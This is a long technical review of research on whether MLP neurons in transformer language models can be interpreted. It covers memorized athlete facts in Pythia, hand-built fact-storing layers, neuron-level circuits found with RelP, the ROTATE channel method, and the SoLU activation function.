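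In Pythia, the team looked at neurons with a significant direct effect on L16H20. Their activation functions supplied a median of only about 23 percent of the excess. Most of it was already in the neurons' input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the two names. The researchers warn that the experiment was complicated and involved many subjective choices, though they say the result held up when they varied those choices. Together with the other two tests, this result makes it very unlikely that the model combines the names in a single step.

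### Hash and lookup

The second hypothesis was that the first few of the five layers act on names like a hash function, which turns each input into an output that looks random, so that even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" would get vectors nearly at right angles despite the shared first name, and later layers would look up the sport from these vectors.

Hashing would solve the problem with crossed names. If all four names have vectors of length 1 at right angles, a neuron can use the sum of the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as its input weights. Its total is then 1 for each real player and 0 for each made-up one. Hashing also needs no knowledge of sport, and even an MLP layer with random weights should be fairly good at it. All the memorized facts would sit in the lookup layers.

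If the early layers only hash, a probe should do no better than chance on their output and then improve suddenly where the lookup begins. Google DeepMind trained probes on 80 percent of the athletes and tested them on the other 20 percent. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Because the probes were tested on new athletes, the early layers' outputs for players of the same sport must already have something in common.

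Pure hashing should also produce similar outputs for real and invented names. The researchers combined all the single-token first names and surnames in their data, which gave them many names that belong to no known athlete. The MLP layers produced larger outputs for the real athletes, and so did MLP 1, which is not one of the five. This rules out hashing that doesn't depend on what the model has memorized. The researchers had not really expected such hashing, because further training would tend to make known names stand out more.

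A third result was more favorable to hashing. If a layer's output is still a sum of one part for each name, the outputs for the two real players must have the same sum as the outputs for the two made-up ones, like the totals in the proof above. Most MLP layers were 60 to 70 percent of the way to breaking this rule completely. In the residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, the figure rose from about 30 percent after layer 2 to 50 percent after layer 6. Hashing predicts this, but so does almost any method that tells real athletes from made-up combinations, so the result is only weak evidence for hashing in particular.

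The researchers found a flaw in another experiment that had looked convincing. For each athlete, they removed every part of the vector that could be built from the other athletes' vectors, then tested whether a neuron that responds to baseball players could still recognize them from what was left. It could, slightly better than chance, which seemed to show that the neuron was using information unique to each player, as a lookup would. But the result would look the same without any lookup if every baseball player's vector were a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. Even 1,500 noisy examples don't determine the shared direction exactly, so some of it survives the removal.

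The remaining, weaker hypothesis is that early layers partly hash the names and also add some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. The team thinks the evidence broadly supports this but calls the hypothesis "extremely hard to falsify".

### The baseball neuron

One neuron, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), did have a recognizable role. Ablating it raised the loss on baseball players in the earlier example. It activates more for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89 percent of the time. Attention head L16H20 reads the neuron's output directly, which raises the logit for baseball and lowers the one for football.

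The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present, because its input and output weights point in fairly similar directions (their cosine similarity is 0.46). To test whether it did anything else, Google DeepMind removed the parts of its input weights that lay along its own output direction and the directions L16H20 uses for baseball. The neuron's score fell only from about 89 to 83 percent, so it must also respond to other information about the players. This may mean that it does some of the lookup.

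Outside the list of athletes, the neuron's responses are less clear-cut. In news articles it also responded somewhat to other sports, such as cricket. Its two odd triggers on Wikipedia, "External" and "goal", may be connected with sport. One reader of the post pointed out that goalkeepers play soccer and that the neuron counts against American football. The team suggested that "External" may have come from articles related to baseball, though they couldn't easily tell which article it was. Even so, they thought it fairly likely that the neuron represents more than baseball.

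A probe for baseball would easily find this neuron, and the neuron does affect the output. But it accounts for only part of the model's answers about baseball, and its input depends on three earlier MLP layers that the team could not explain.

### Why there may be no steps to find

After these results, the Google DeepMind team asked whether they should expect the kind of explanation they wanted to exist. They define a pure memorization task as one where earlier examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't tell us which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

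The argument distinguishes microfeatures, which pick out one example or a few closely related ones, such as "this is Michael Jordan", from macrofeatures, which apply to many examples, such as "the first name is George". Interpretable circuits usually rely on macrofeatures. For example, an image network can recognize a circle by first finding edges, because edges are useful across many images.

In pure memorization, no macrofeature available in the input helps with the answer. If one did, it would also help with new examples, and the task would no longer be pure memorization. The network might still represent macrofeatures, and Pythia does carry the first name through all five layers, but they don't explain how it finds the sport. Any other intermediate feature can only be a mixture of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other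 numbers for everyone else, with no concept that explains these values.

We can always describe such a neuron exactly by listing its output for every name. The network's output is then a sum of 50,000 of these lists, which training has adjusted until the total for the right sport is usually the highest. But this description is hardly shorter than a full list of the network's answers. The team argues that pure memorization allows no better description, just as a printed table of names and sports has no inner mechanism.

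However, the argument is about concepts, and a layer could be organized in a readable way without them. One neuron per athlete would be easy to understand, even though "this is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. The researchers mention another possibility, that each neuron makes a weak prediction and the network adds up thousands of unrelated ones. They didn't see how to search through such ideas efficiently, because every time they ruled one out, a slightly different one was still possible.

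### How far the argument applies

Recalling an athlete's sport takes memorization, but general patterns also help. The last token of a name predicts the sport better than uninformed guessing, and names also reflect where people come from, which is somewhat correlated with the sports they play. Google DeepMind calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but exceptions such as "children" have to be memorized. Each rule of thumb gives researchers a macrofeature to look for. The team believes such rules could not come close to the model's accuracy on sports, so most of the task would still be memorization.

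Some facts can also be predicted from others. Someone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball in the NBA, so a model could save space by memorizing the team and deriving the sport and league. The nine facts about Michael Jordan included all three of these, but their correlations were still low. Either these layers don't derive some facts from others, or ablating one neuron at a time is too crude to show that they do.

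A more serious problem is that the task uses little of the network. The five layers have about 260 million weights, but recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes fewer than 2,400 bits. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that 1,500 facts leave 50,000 neurons underdetermined, and they expect the model to have memorized more than 50,000 facts in total. A neuron that looks arbitrary on a list of athletes might follow a clear rule on a broader range of text. The way they chose the athletes also adds some noise. If the model guesses a sport for a thousand unfamiliar athletes, about a third of the guesses will be right, and some of those athletes may have passed the 50 percent threshold.

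Small artificial networks could avoid these problems. The team trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random yes-or-no labels, a task with no rules of thumb and no facts the researchers didn't know about. They report that these networks were no easier to interpret, with neither sparse structure nor meaningful intermediate states. This would be good evidence for the view, but the post on memorization includes none of the experiments, so readers can't judge how hard the team looked or which methods it used. When Lawrence Chan asked about this, Nanda and colleagues said they had left the experiments out because the results were all negative.

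Chan also gave a purer example from real language models, some of which can reproduce canary strings, unique strings that people put into documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. Such a string has no structure that would help to predict it, so the argument applies to it in full. In the worst case, Chan wrote, a network that hashes and looks up would contain no interesting features to recover. Canary strings show that some of what a model does is pure memorization, but they don't show how much of the early layers' work is memorization.

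Neel Nanda reviewed the project about a year after the posts appeared. Nanda still thought it had been a good idea to try, and trusted its account of the overall circuit more than most studies of factual recall. But Nanda called the results "fairly negative", said the work had taken much longer than it should have, and concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. The project had also moved Nanda away from the goal of fully reverse engineering a model. These are reasons to stop trying, but they don't show that there is nothing to find.

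### Fact-storing layers built by hand

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated weights that make an MLP layer store a given list of facts, instead of analyzing a trained layer. Each fact links a key, such as the vector for "France", to a value, such as the vector for "Paris". The layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value.

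Such a layer has a minimum size. With |K| keys and |V| possible values, there are $|V|^{|K|}$ lists of facts, and specifying one takes $|K|\log_2|V|$ bits. For 50,000 facts with 50,000 possible answers, that is about 780,000 bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as $|K|\log|V|$.

Readable designs can be far from this limit. In Pythia 2.8B a neuron has 5,120 weights, so one neuron for each of the 50,000 facts would take 256 million weights. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a layout that uses even more neurons, three for every pairing of a subject with a possible answer. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, that is 13,500 neurons, more than a whole layer of Pythia 2.8B has. There is therefore strong pressure during training toward a more compact design.

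The Stanford construction starts from a simple case, which the group explains in a blog post, *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*. In terms of names, it works like this:

1. Give every token its own axis, and write a name as +1 on the axis of the first name and −1 on the axis of the surname.
2. Use one gated neuron for each first name. The gate of the "Michael" neuron is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise.
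3. In the neuron's other input weights, store one number for each surname, with its sign reversed. For "Michael Jordan", the −1 restores the sign, and the neuron outputs the number stored for Jordan.

With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 neurons can store a separate number for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different tokens. Each neuron is one row of a table, which makes the layer easy to read. A lookup table can therefore be both compact and readable, at least when its neurons have gates and every token has its own axis.

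Real models have far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the tokens can't each have their own axis. The general construction therefore uses random weights for the gates. Once these are fixed, the output depends linearly on the other input weights, which can be found by solving a system of equations with one equation per fact. Each of these solved weights generally depends on the whole list of facts, and no neuron stands for a particular name.

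This gives one number per key, while a value is a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers. But the layer only has to make the right value score highest, so it can produce a much shorter code and expand it with a random matrix. The code's length grows with $\log|V|$, so for values that are well spread out, the number of weights grows as $|K|\log|V|$, which matches the limit up to a constant factor.

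This result supports part of the lookup-table view. An MLP layer can store facts at close to the best possible rate with random gates, so efficient recall doesn't require meaningful neurons. But the result doesn't show that trained layers work the same way. In the group's tests, ordinary training produced layers about 20 times smaller than the constructed ones for the same number of facts. The trained layers therefore use a considerably more efficient method, which might be more or less readable.

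There is some evidence of a connection between the two. Dugan and colleagues defined a measure of how easy a set of values is to tell apart, and it accurately predicted how large both constructed and trained layers had to be. But the trained layers in this comparison had learned random lists of facts with random vectors as keys. The task didn't include names that share a token, and it didn't require the same neurons to handle grammar. The researchers also had to change the design of a one-layer transformer, for example by removing the residual connections, before it could use the constructed layers.

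In a follow-up, *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap with trained layers to a factor of 6 to 10. They also replaced the entire MLP layer of a one-layer transformer with one that stored a revised list of facts, which they could do without knowing where in the layer any fact was stored. After they changed 10 percent of the facts, the model scored 0.999 on a test that combines getting the new facts right, keeping the old ones and handling rephrased questions. The best competing method, which adjusts the existing weights, scored 0.550.

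The follow-up also proves that any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory that compares a new input with a set of stored examples and adds up their outputs, weighted by similarity. The proof works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, whether or not the layer memorized them, so the rewriting can't show what a trained layer has stored. The rewriting also needs at least as many examples as the layer has neurons. Pythia's layers have about 10,000 each, so the 1,500 athletes would not be enough. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis so far covers constructed layers in a single-layer transformer, and they leave the layers of pretrained language models to future work.

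## The view that neurons are readable and the methods were at fault

Superposition and memorization would both make the model itself the source of the difficulty, but the difficulty could also come from the methods used to study it. Researchers judged most neurons by a few passages that activated them strongly, and some studies concluded that neurons were inferior to other units without measuring neurons. If the methods were at fault, researchers gave up on neurons too early, and better methods should show that neurons have functions a person can describe.

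### What the strongest examples hide

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested the usual method on BERT, an older model that encodes sentences instead of continuing them. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four text collections. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences were about dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

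Any one of these collections would have been enough to label a neuron confidently. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences, but each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 percent of sets of ten random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say the illusion arises mainly because each collection covers only a narrow part of English and BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors with something in common, whether or not the direction means anything.

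The "neurons" in this study, however, are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. The architecture gives that output no privileged basis, so it isn't surprising that its coordinates did no better than random directions. The study provides strong evidence against judging a direction by its top examples from one source, but little evidence about whether MLP neurons have clear meanings.

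*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that MLP neurons whose output weights favor one particular next token may be less prone to the illusion, since that token gives them a fixed role in any context. The top examples for each neuron in the study came from at least two kinds of source. The paper concedes that a neuron that reaches its maximum only in ordinary prose could still mislead, and it did not examine weaker activations.

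Better sampling can also make MLP neurons look less readable, as it did for the "social security" neurons in Pythia.

### Measuring neurons instead of layer outputs

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a different mistake affected research on circuits. When earlier studies compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they often used the MLP layer's outputs after the multiplication by $W_{\text{out}}$, which are coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron writes a whole vector to the stream, so a job done by one neuron shows up as small changes in thousands of output coordinates.

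Arora and colleagues compared the two choices in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should assign a higher logit to "have" than to "has". The score m is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the incorrect one. They chose each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences, with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

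To test a circuit, they kept its neurons working and set all others to their average activations, while the rest of the model, including attention, ran as usual. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where m(none) is the score when every neuron is at its average. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4.6 and the model with no working neurons 1, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but disables the circuit and keeps everything else. It should be close to 0, because a high value would mean that neurons outside the circuit can do the same job.

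They first chose neurons with integrated gradients, a standard method that moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages its estimated influence on the score. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates, and the factor was similar in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from comparing them with output coordinates instead of neuron activations, although circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits.

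### RelP

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a method they developed at the same time as another group. RelP simplifies the model for a given text so that each component's contribution is easier to calculate.

1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. Freeze every attention pattern at its recorded value, along with the factor by which the model rescales the stream before each layer.
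3. In each gated neuron, call the gate reading g and the other reading u. The activation function Swish multiplies g by a number σ(g) between 0 and 1. Freeze only σ(g), so that the neuron computes a constant times g times u.
4. Work backward from the score to find how much a small change in each neuron's activation would alter it. Halve the result wherever the path goes through a product of g and u.
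5. Multiply each neuron's result by the difference between its activations on the two sentences, average over all the pairs, and keep the neurons with the highest totals.

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose g is 2, u is 3 and the frozen factor is 0.88, so the neuron's activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. A small change in g changes the activation by 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 times as much, and multiplying 2.64 by g gives 5.28. The same calculation for u gives 5.28. Without halving, g and u would together get credit for twice the neuron's activation.

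RelP partly solves the problem with Golden's exact linear maps, in which "Michael" disappeared from the explanation of the AND gate. It keeps both readings and gives each name half the credit, but the equal split is a convention, and the result still describes only one text at a time.

RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients used ten. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits were as small as those built from SAE features. The researchers tested every circuit in the original model, not the simplified one, so these results don't depend on the simplification being accurate.

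The results depend on what counts as part of the circuit. A neuron that activates equally for singular and plural subjects keeps its normal effect when it is set to its average, so it can be left out even if it is essential for reading the sentence. The 200 neurons therefore explain the choice between two verb forms, but they may not include every neuron the model needs to read the sentence. Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers chose them without paired sentences and set the others to zero, so their advantage over the alternatives doesn't depend on averaging.

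The connections between neurons are far less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### What the neurons in a circuit respond to

Some neurons in the agreement circuit have descriptions that fit its task. One in layer 17, for example, responds to plural nouns in several languages. The descriptions of others fit less well. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject's position is in layer 19. It activates negatively on English plural subjects such as "they" and positively, though less consistently, on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Automatic descriptions of other neurons in the circuit mention chemical production, the word "Times" and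 the letter "G" in connection with train stations.

Superposition could produce this result. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and train stations, it will seem to respond only to plural subjects in a test whose sentences all follow one template and never mention a station. A small set of neurons can therefore control the choice of verb even if none of them has a single meaning, much as the three "social security" neurons identify that phrase only in combination.

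The study's most detailed example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps to answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced how a model answers such questions using transcoders, wide networks trained to imitate MLP layers. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary neurons would show the same steps in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

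RelP selected 257 neurons. Each had descriptions written by a language model and chosen for how well they predicted the neuron's activations. The researchers picked 23 of these neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, which matched the steps found at Anthropic.

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
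| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston |
| Texas | 2 | (none given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of the 50 questions they tried, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

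These interventions are better evidence than top examples, because they test what the neurons do. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained. Some of the descriptions are also an odd match for the neurons' supposed roles. A neuron described as responding to Houston may well help the model recognize Dallas, but we couldn't have inferred that from its description alone.

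The method also found neurons for arithmetic. In addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, one neuron's influence depended on the last digit of the answer and another's on the tens digit. The researchers searched for neurons with exactly these properties, so the result shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

### Consistent neurons in code and mathematics

If neurons have stable functions, their contributions should be consistent across texts of the same kind. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency for programming and mathematics. For each neuron and token, it calculated how far the neuron's output vector pointed in the same direction as the whole layer's output. Neurons scored highly if their contributions were large and positive on average and varied little. The paper excluded neurons that also scored highly on ordinary Wikipedia text, because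 polysemantic neurons might support many abilities at once.

Setting the top 1 percent of mathematics neurons in each MLP layer of OLMo 3.1 32B to zero reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 86 to 57 percent, and on competition problems from 80 to 14 percent. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 85 to 83 percent.

They also tried a much narrower target, Python comprehensions, which build a list or similar object in a single expression. Suppressing ten neurons per layer in a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, cut the number of answers with a comprehension from 55 to 16 on one programming benchmark and from 36 to 14 on another.

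Some of the damage is hard to interpret. In another test on Qwen3 4B, without the Wikipedia filter, suppressing five MLP neurons per layer reduced accuracy on one set of Python problems from 84 percent to zero. On the set used to choose the neurons, accuracy fell only from 82 to 74 percent. Both sets ask for short programs, so the drop to zero may come more from a change in how the model formatted its answers than from a loss of programming ability.

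Wang and colleagues show that some neurons contribute steadily within one kind of text, which is a weaker property than having one meaning. A neuron could help with every Python program and also respond to German cooking recipes, and the scores would show this only if the tested texts included recipes.

### Four kinds of activation

Methods designed for ordinary neurons can miss much of what gated neurons do. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies Swish(g) by u. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative numbers to values between about −0.28 and 0. The neuron can therefore be active in four ways, one for each combination of the signs of g and u.

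| Gate reading g | Other reading u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be large |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be large |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, usually small |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, usually small |

A negative activation reverses the vector that the neuron writes, so tokens it would otherwise promote become less likely. If a researcher lists only the largest positive activations, nearly all the examples will come from the first row.

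Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show examples for each row separately. One of their cases is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B. Its output weights match the direction for "again", and both sets of input weights point the opposite way. If the stream already points toward "again" as the next word, both readings are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds more of "again".

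The examples confirmed this only for the last row. When both readings were negative, the strongest activations often came where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, as after "once". When both were positive, the two strongest examples were "door" and the end of "volcanoes", with no visible pattern. A positive gate with a negative second reading tended to occur before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead", while a negative gate with a positive second reading showed no pattern. A conventional list would have missed the readable activations because they are much smaller than the others.

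The example supports both sides. The usual method would have missed the neuron's clearest function, but the better method still left two of the neuron's four kinds of activation unexplained.

### Information below zero

Researchers have also ignored negative inputs to the activation function. In older models with ReLU, these inputs can't affect later layers, but GELU and Swish let some information through. For example, GELU turns −0.75 into about −0.17 and −3 into almost zero, so the two can affect later layers differently.

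Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied a small group of neurons whose totals before the activation function are distributed very differently from a bell curve. These neurons give very different totals for similar inputs. In one neuron in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B, the pairs it separated most were mainly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both totals were negative, so reading the texts with the highest activations would not reveal how the neuron separates them.

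To test whether the negative values matter, the researchers replaced them with zero in a few of these neurons and left the positive values alone. Doing this to 2 percent of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which means their predictions got much worse. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. In Mistral, changing 1 percent of the layer's neurons, chosen from this same group, harmed predictions as much as changing about half of the layer's neurons from the opposite end of the range, where the totals are closest to a bell curve.

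The damage was also specific to grammar. Kong and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the models assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Accuracy dropped sharply after the change to 1 percent of neurons, but not after the much larger change that harmed general predictions just as much.

Early layers were the most sensitive. Changing only the first four layers of Llama raised errors by 20 percent on words such as "ever", which usually need a negative context. This suggests that researchers overlooked important activity in the layers they found hardest to read. But those layers may still be hard to read even with the right method. Kong and colleagues chose these neurons for being unusually entangled, and the finding adds another range of values that an explanation has to cover.

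### Splitting a neuron into channels

If a neuron has several functions, it may be possible to list them. Avrahamy and colleagues do this with ROTATE, which uses only the model's weights. Because ROTATE doesn't run any text through the model, the choice of text can't bias which functions it finds.

It relies on the idea that a vector with one clear meaning should affect a few related tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the unembedding gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and kurtosis measures how much a few of these scores stand out:

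$$\text{kurtosis} = \text{average of}\left(\frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)^4 - 3$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0, while a list of 10,000 scores that are all 0 except for a single 1 has a kurtosis of nearly 10,000. As a check, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. In Llama 2 7B, the typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

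ROTATE then looks for directions with high kurtosis near each of the neuron's weight vectors.

1. Turn the weight vector slightly, adjusting the turn to increase kurtosis. A penalty for moving away from the original vector stops the search from drifting to an unrelated concept.
2. Save the result, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel.
3. Hide the tokens that stood out, so that the next search has to find others.
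4. Repeat until there are 50 channels.

For example, a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B needs separate labels for its positive and negative activations. It activates positively on technical text about negation or plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One gate channel corresponds to "negative" and another to "until". The output channels explain why positive activations promote words such as "positive" and "negative", while negative activations promote "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

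The researchers tested each channel by having a language model write a description of it, then 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. They compared ROTATE with SAE features that pointed in similar directions to the neuron's weights.

| Model and layer | ROTATE channels that passed | Best SAE method | Random |
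|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained to describe the residual stream, not to break neurons into parts. But ROTATE also did well against descriptions based on a neuron's top examples. The researchers combined the channels into a description of the whole neuron and asked another language model which description better explained a given activation. For moderately strong activations in Llama, those ranked 100 to 500, ROTATE won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons with the best existing set of descriptions. Its advantage was greatest in this range, which fits the criticism that top examples don't show what neurons do the rest of the time.

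The tests matter because the channels are not obvious from the weights. For 20 neurons in Gemma, the researchers checked where each channel's top tokens ranked in the neuron's original list of scores. The median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, roughly what random tokens would give. They take this to mean the channels reveal something a simple reading of the weights misses. It also means a plausible list of tokens is not enough to show that a channel is real. In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the test with written sentences.

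ROTATE is a better way to read neurons, but it assumes they are polysemantic. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, so at 50 channels per vector it has 150 channels. If a neuron like this counts as readable, this view differs from the superposition view mostly in whether to start from a neuron and list its features or from a feature and list its neurons.

### The early layers again

The case for readable neurons is weakest in the early layers, where the original difficulty was greatest. In the agreement circuit, the highest-scoring neurons were all in layer 12 or later, out of Llama's 32 layers. The capitals circuit did include early neurons, such as the Houston neuron in the first layer, but recognizing a familiar city is easier than telling Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan.

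In Llama, the share of ROTATE's channels that passed was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8, compared with 0.71 in layer 18. In Gemma, the share stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 from layer 2 to layer 24, and ROTATE's lead over SAEs was slightly larger in layer 4 than in layer 18. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that neurons in early layers may encode information in a more distributed way, but the evidence for this comes mainly from Llama.

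They also measured how much of a neuron's behavior its channels cover. They gave a language model a passage that strongly activated the neuron and had it pick the right channel's description from five. It picked correctly 36 percent of the time for neurons in layer 8 of Llama and 55 percent of the time for those in layer 18. Chance was 20 percent.

The method may cause some of this gap. ROTATE describes weights by the tokens they favor in the unembedding, but Llama's early layers represent tokens in different directions from the unembedding. ROTATE also can't describe neurons that track position, which Voita and colleagues found in the second layer of OPT. A low score in an early layer could therefore mean that the neurons have many unrelated functions, or that they have clear functions a list of tokens can't express.

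## The view that the architecture causes the difficulty

RelP and ROTATE work on trained models as they are, but researchers can also change the architecture. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues point out that nobody designed transformer MLP layers to avoid polysemantic neurons. Engineers chose the activation function, width and gates because they lowered the loss. If other designs predict text equally well and are much easier to understand, the difficulty comes largely from which design happened to become standard. Researchers can test this by training a model with a different kind of layer, then checking how well the model predicts text and how much of the layer a person can understand.

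### An activation function that makes neurons compete

GELU, the usual activation function at the time, multiplies each neuron's total by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that total. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a number that depends on the other neurons too:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

SoLU stands for softmax linear unit. The softmax gives every neuron a share, and the shares sum to one, so a neuron with a large total input leaves little for the rest.

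| Totals | Shares | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | about 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | about 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |

The vectors in the second and last rows both start with length 4. SoLU shortens the second row's vector to about 3.8 and the last row's to 1. A feature on a single neuron therefore gets through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. Training should then favor features that sit on single neurons, because spread-out features have little effect on later layers.

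### The blinded test

The team trained SoLU models and ordinary models in five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, and drew 60 neurons at random from each model. Another 60 came from a control model described below, for a total of 660. Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically spent one to two minutes looking at 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

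In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable with the ordinary activation function and about 60 percent with SoLU. In the 64-layer models, which had about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 and 42 percent. With 60 neurons examined per model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. The researchers don't know why the gain shrank. They suggest, among other explanations, that the largest model's neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognize.

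One judge, who was less willing to overlook weak activations, accepted about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons and about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons.

The researchers report that interpretability improved most in the early layers, where they had been stuck before. In SoLU models they easily understood many early neurons, including the three for "die" in different languages. Their claim about early layers is based on their experience exploring both kinds of model, since the blinded test compared only whole models.

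### What the extra LayerNorm let through

A model that used SoLU alone predicted text only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team fixed this by adding a LayerNorm straight after SoLU. A LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number, then divides each result by the list's standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models of every size performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. All the SoLU neurons in the blinded test came from models with the LayerNorm. The control model had the LayerNorm but not SoLU, and its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models.

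The LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. It turns (2, 0, 2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1), and it turns (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into exactly the same thing. If SoLU shrinks a feature because many neurons share it, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again, as long as no strong single-neuron feature is active at the same time. The shares in the softmax all have the same denominator, so the LayerNorm cancels it completely:

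$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The competition between neurons therefore changes the pre-LayerNorm activations that researchers look at, but the denominator that produces this competition does not affect the layer's output.

To see whether trained models exploit this, one of the researchers examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. The researcher sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description, using activations from before and after the LayerNorm. Among passages with weak activations, far more were unrelated to the description after the LayerNorm than before. The check was informal, covered only one neuron, and was not blinded.

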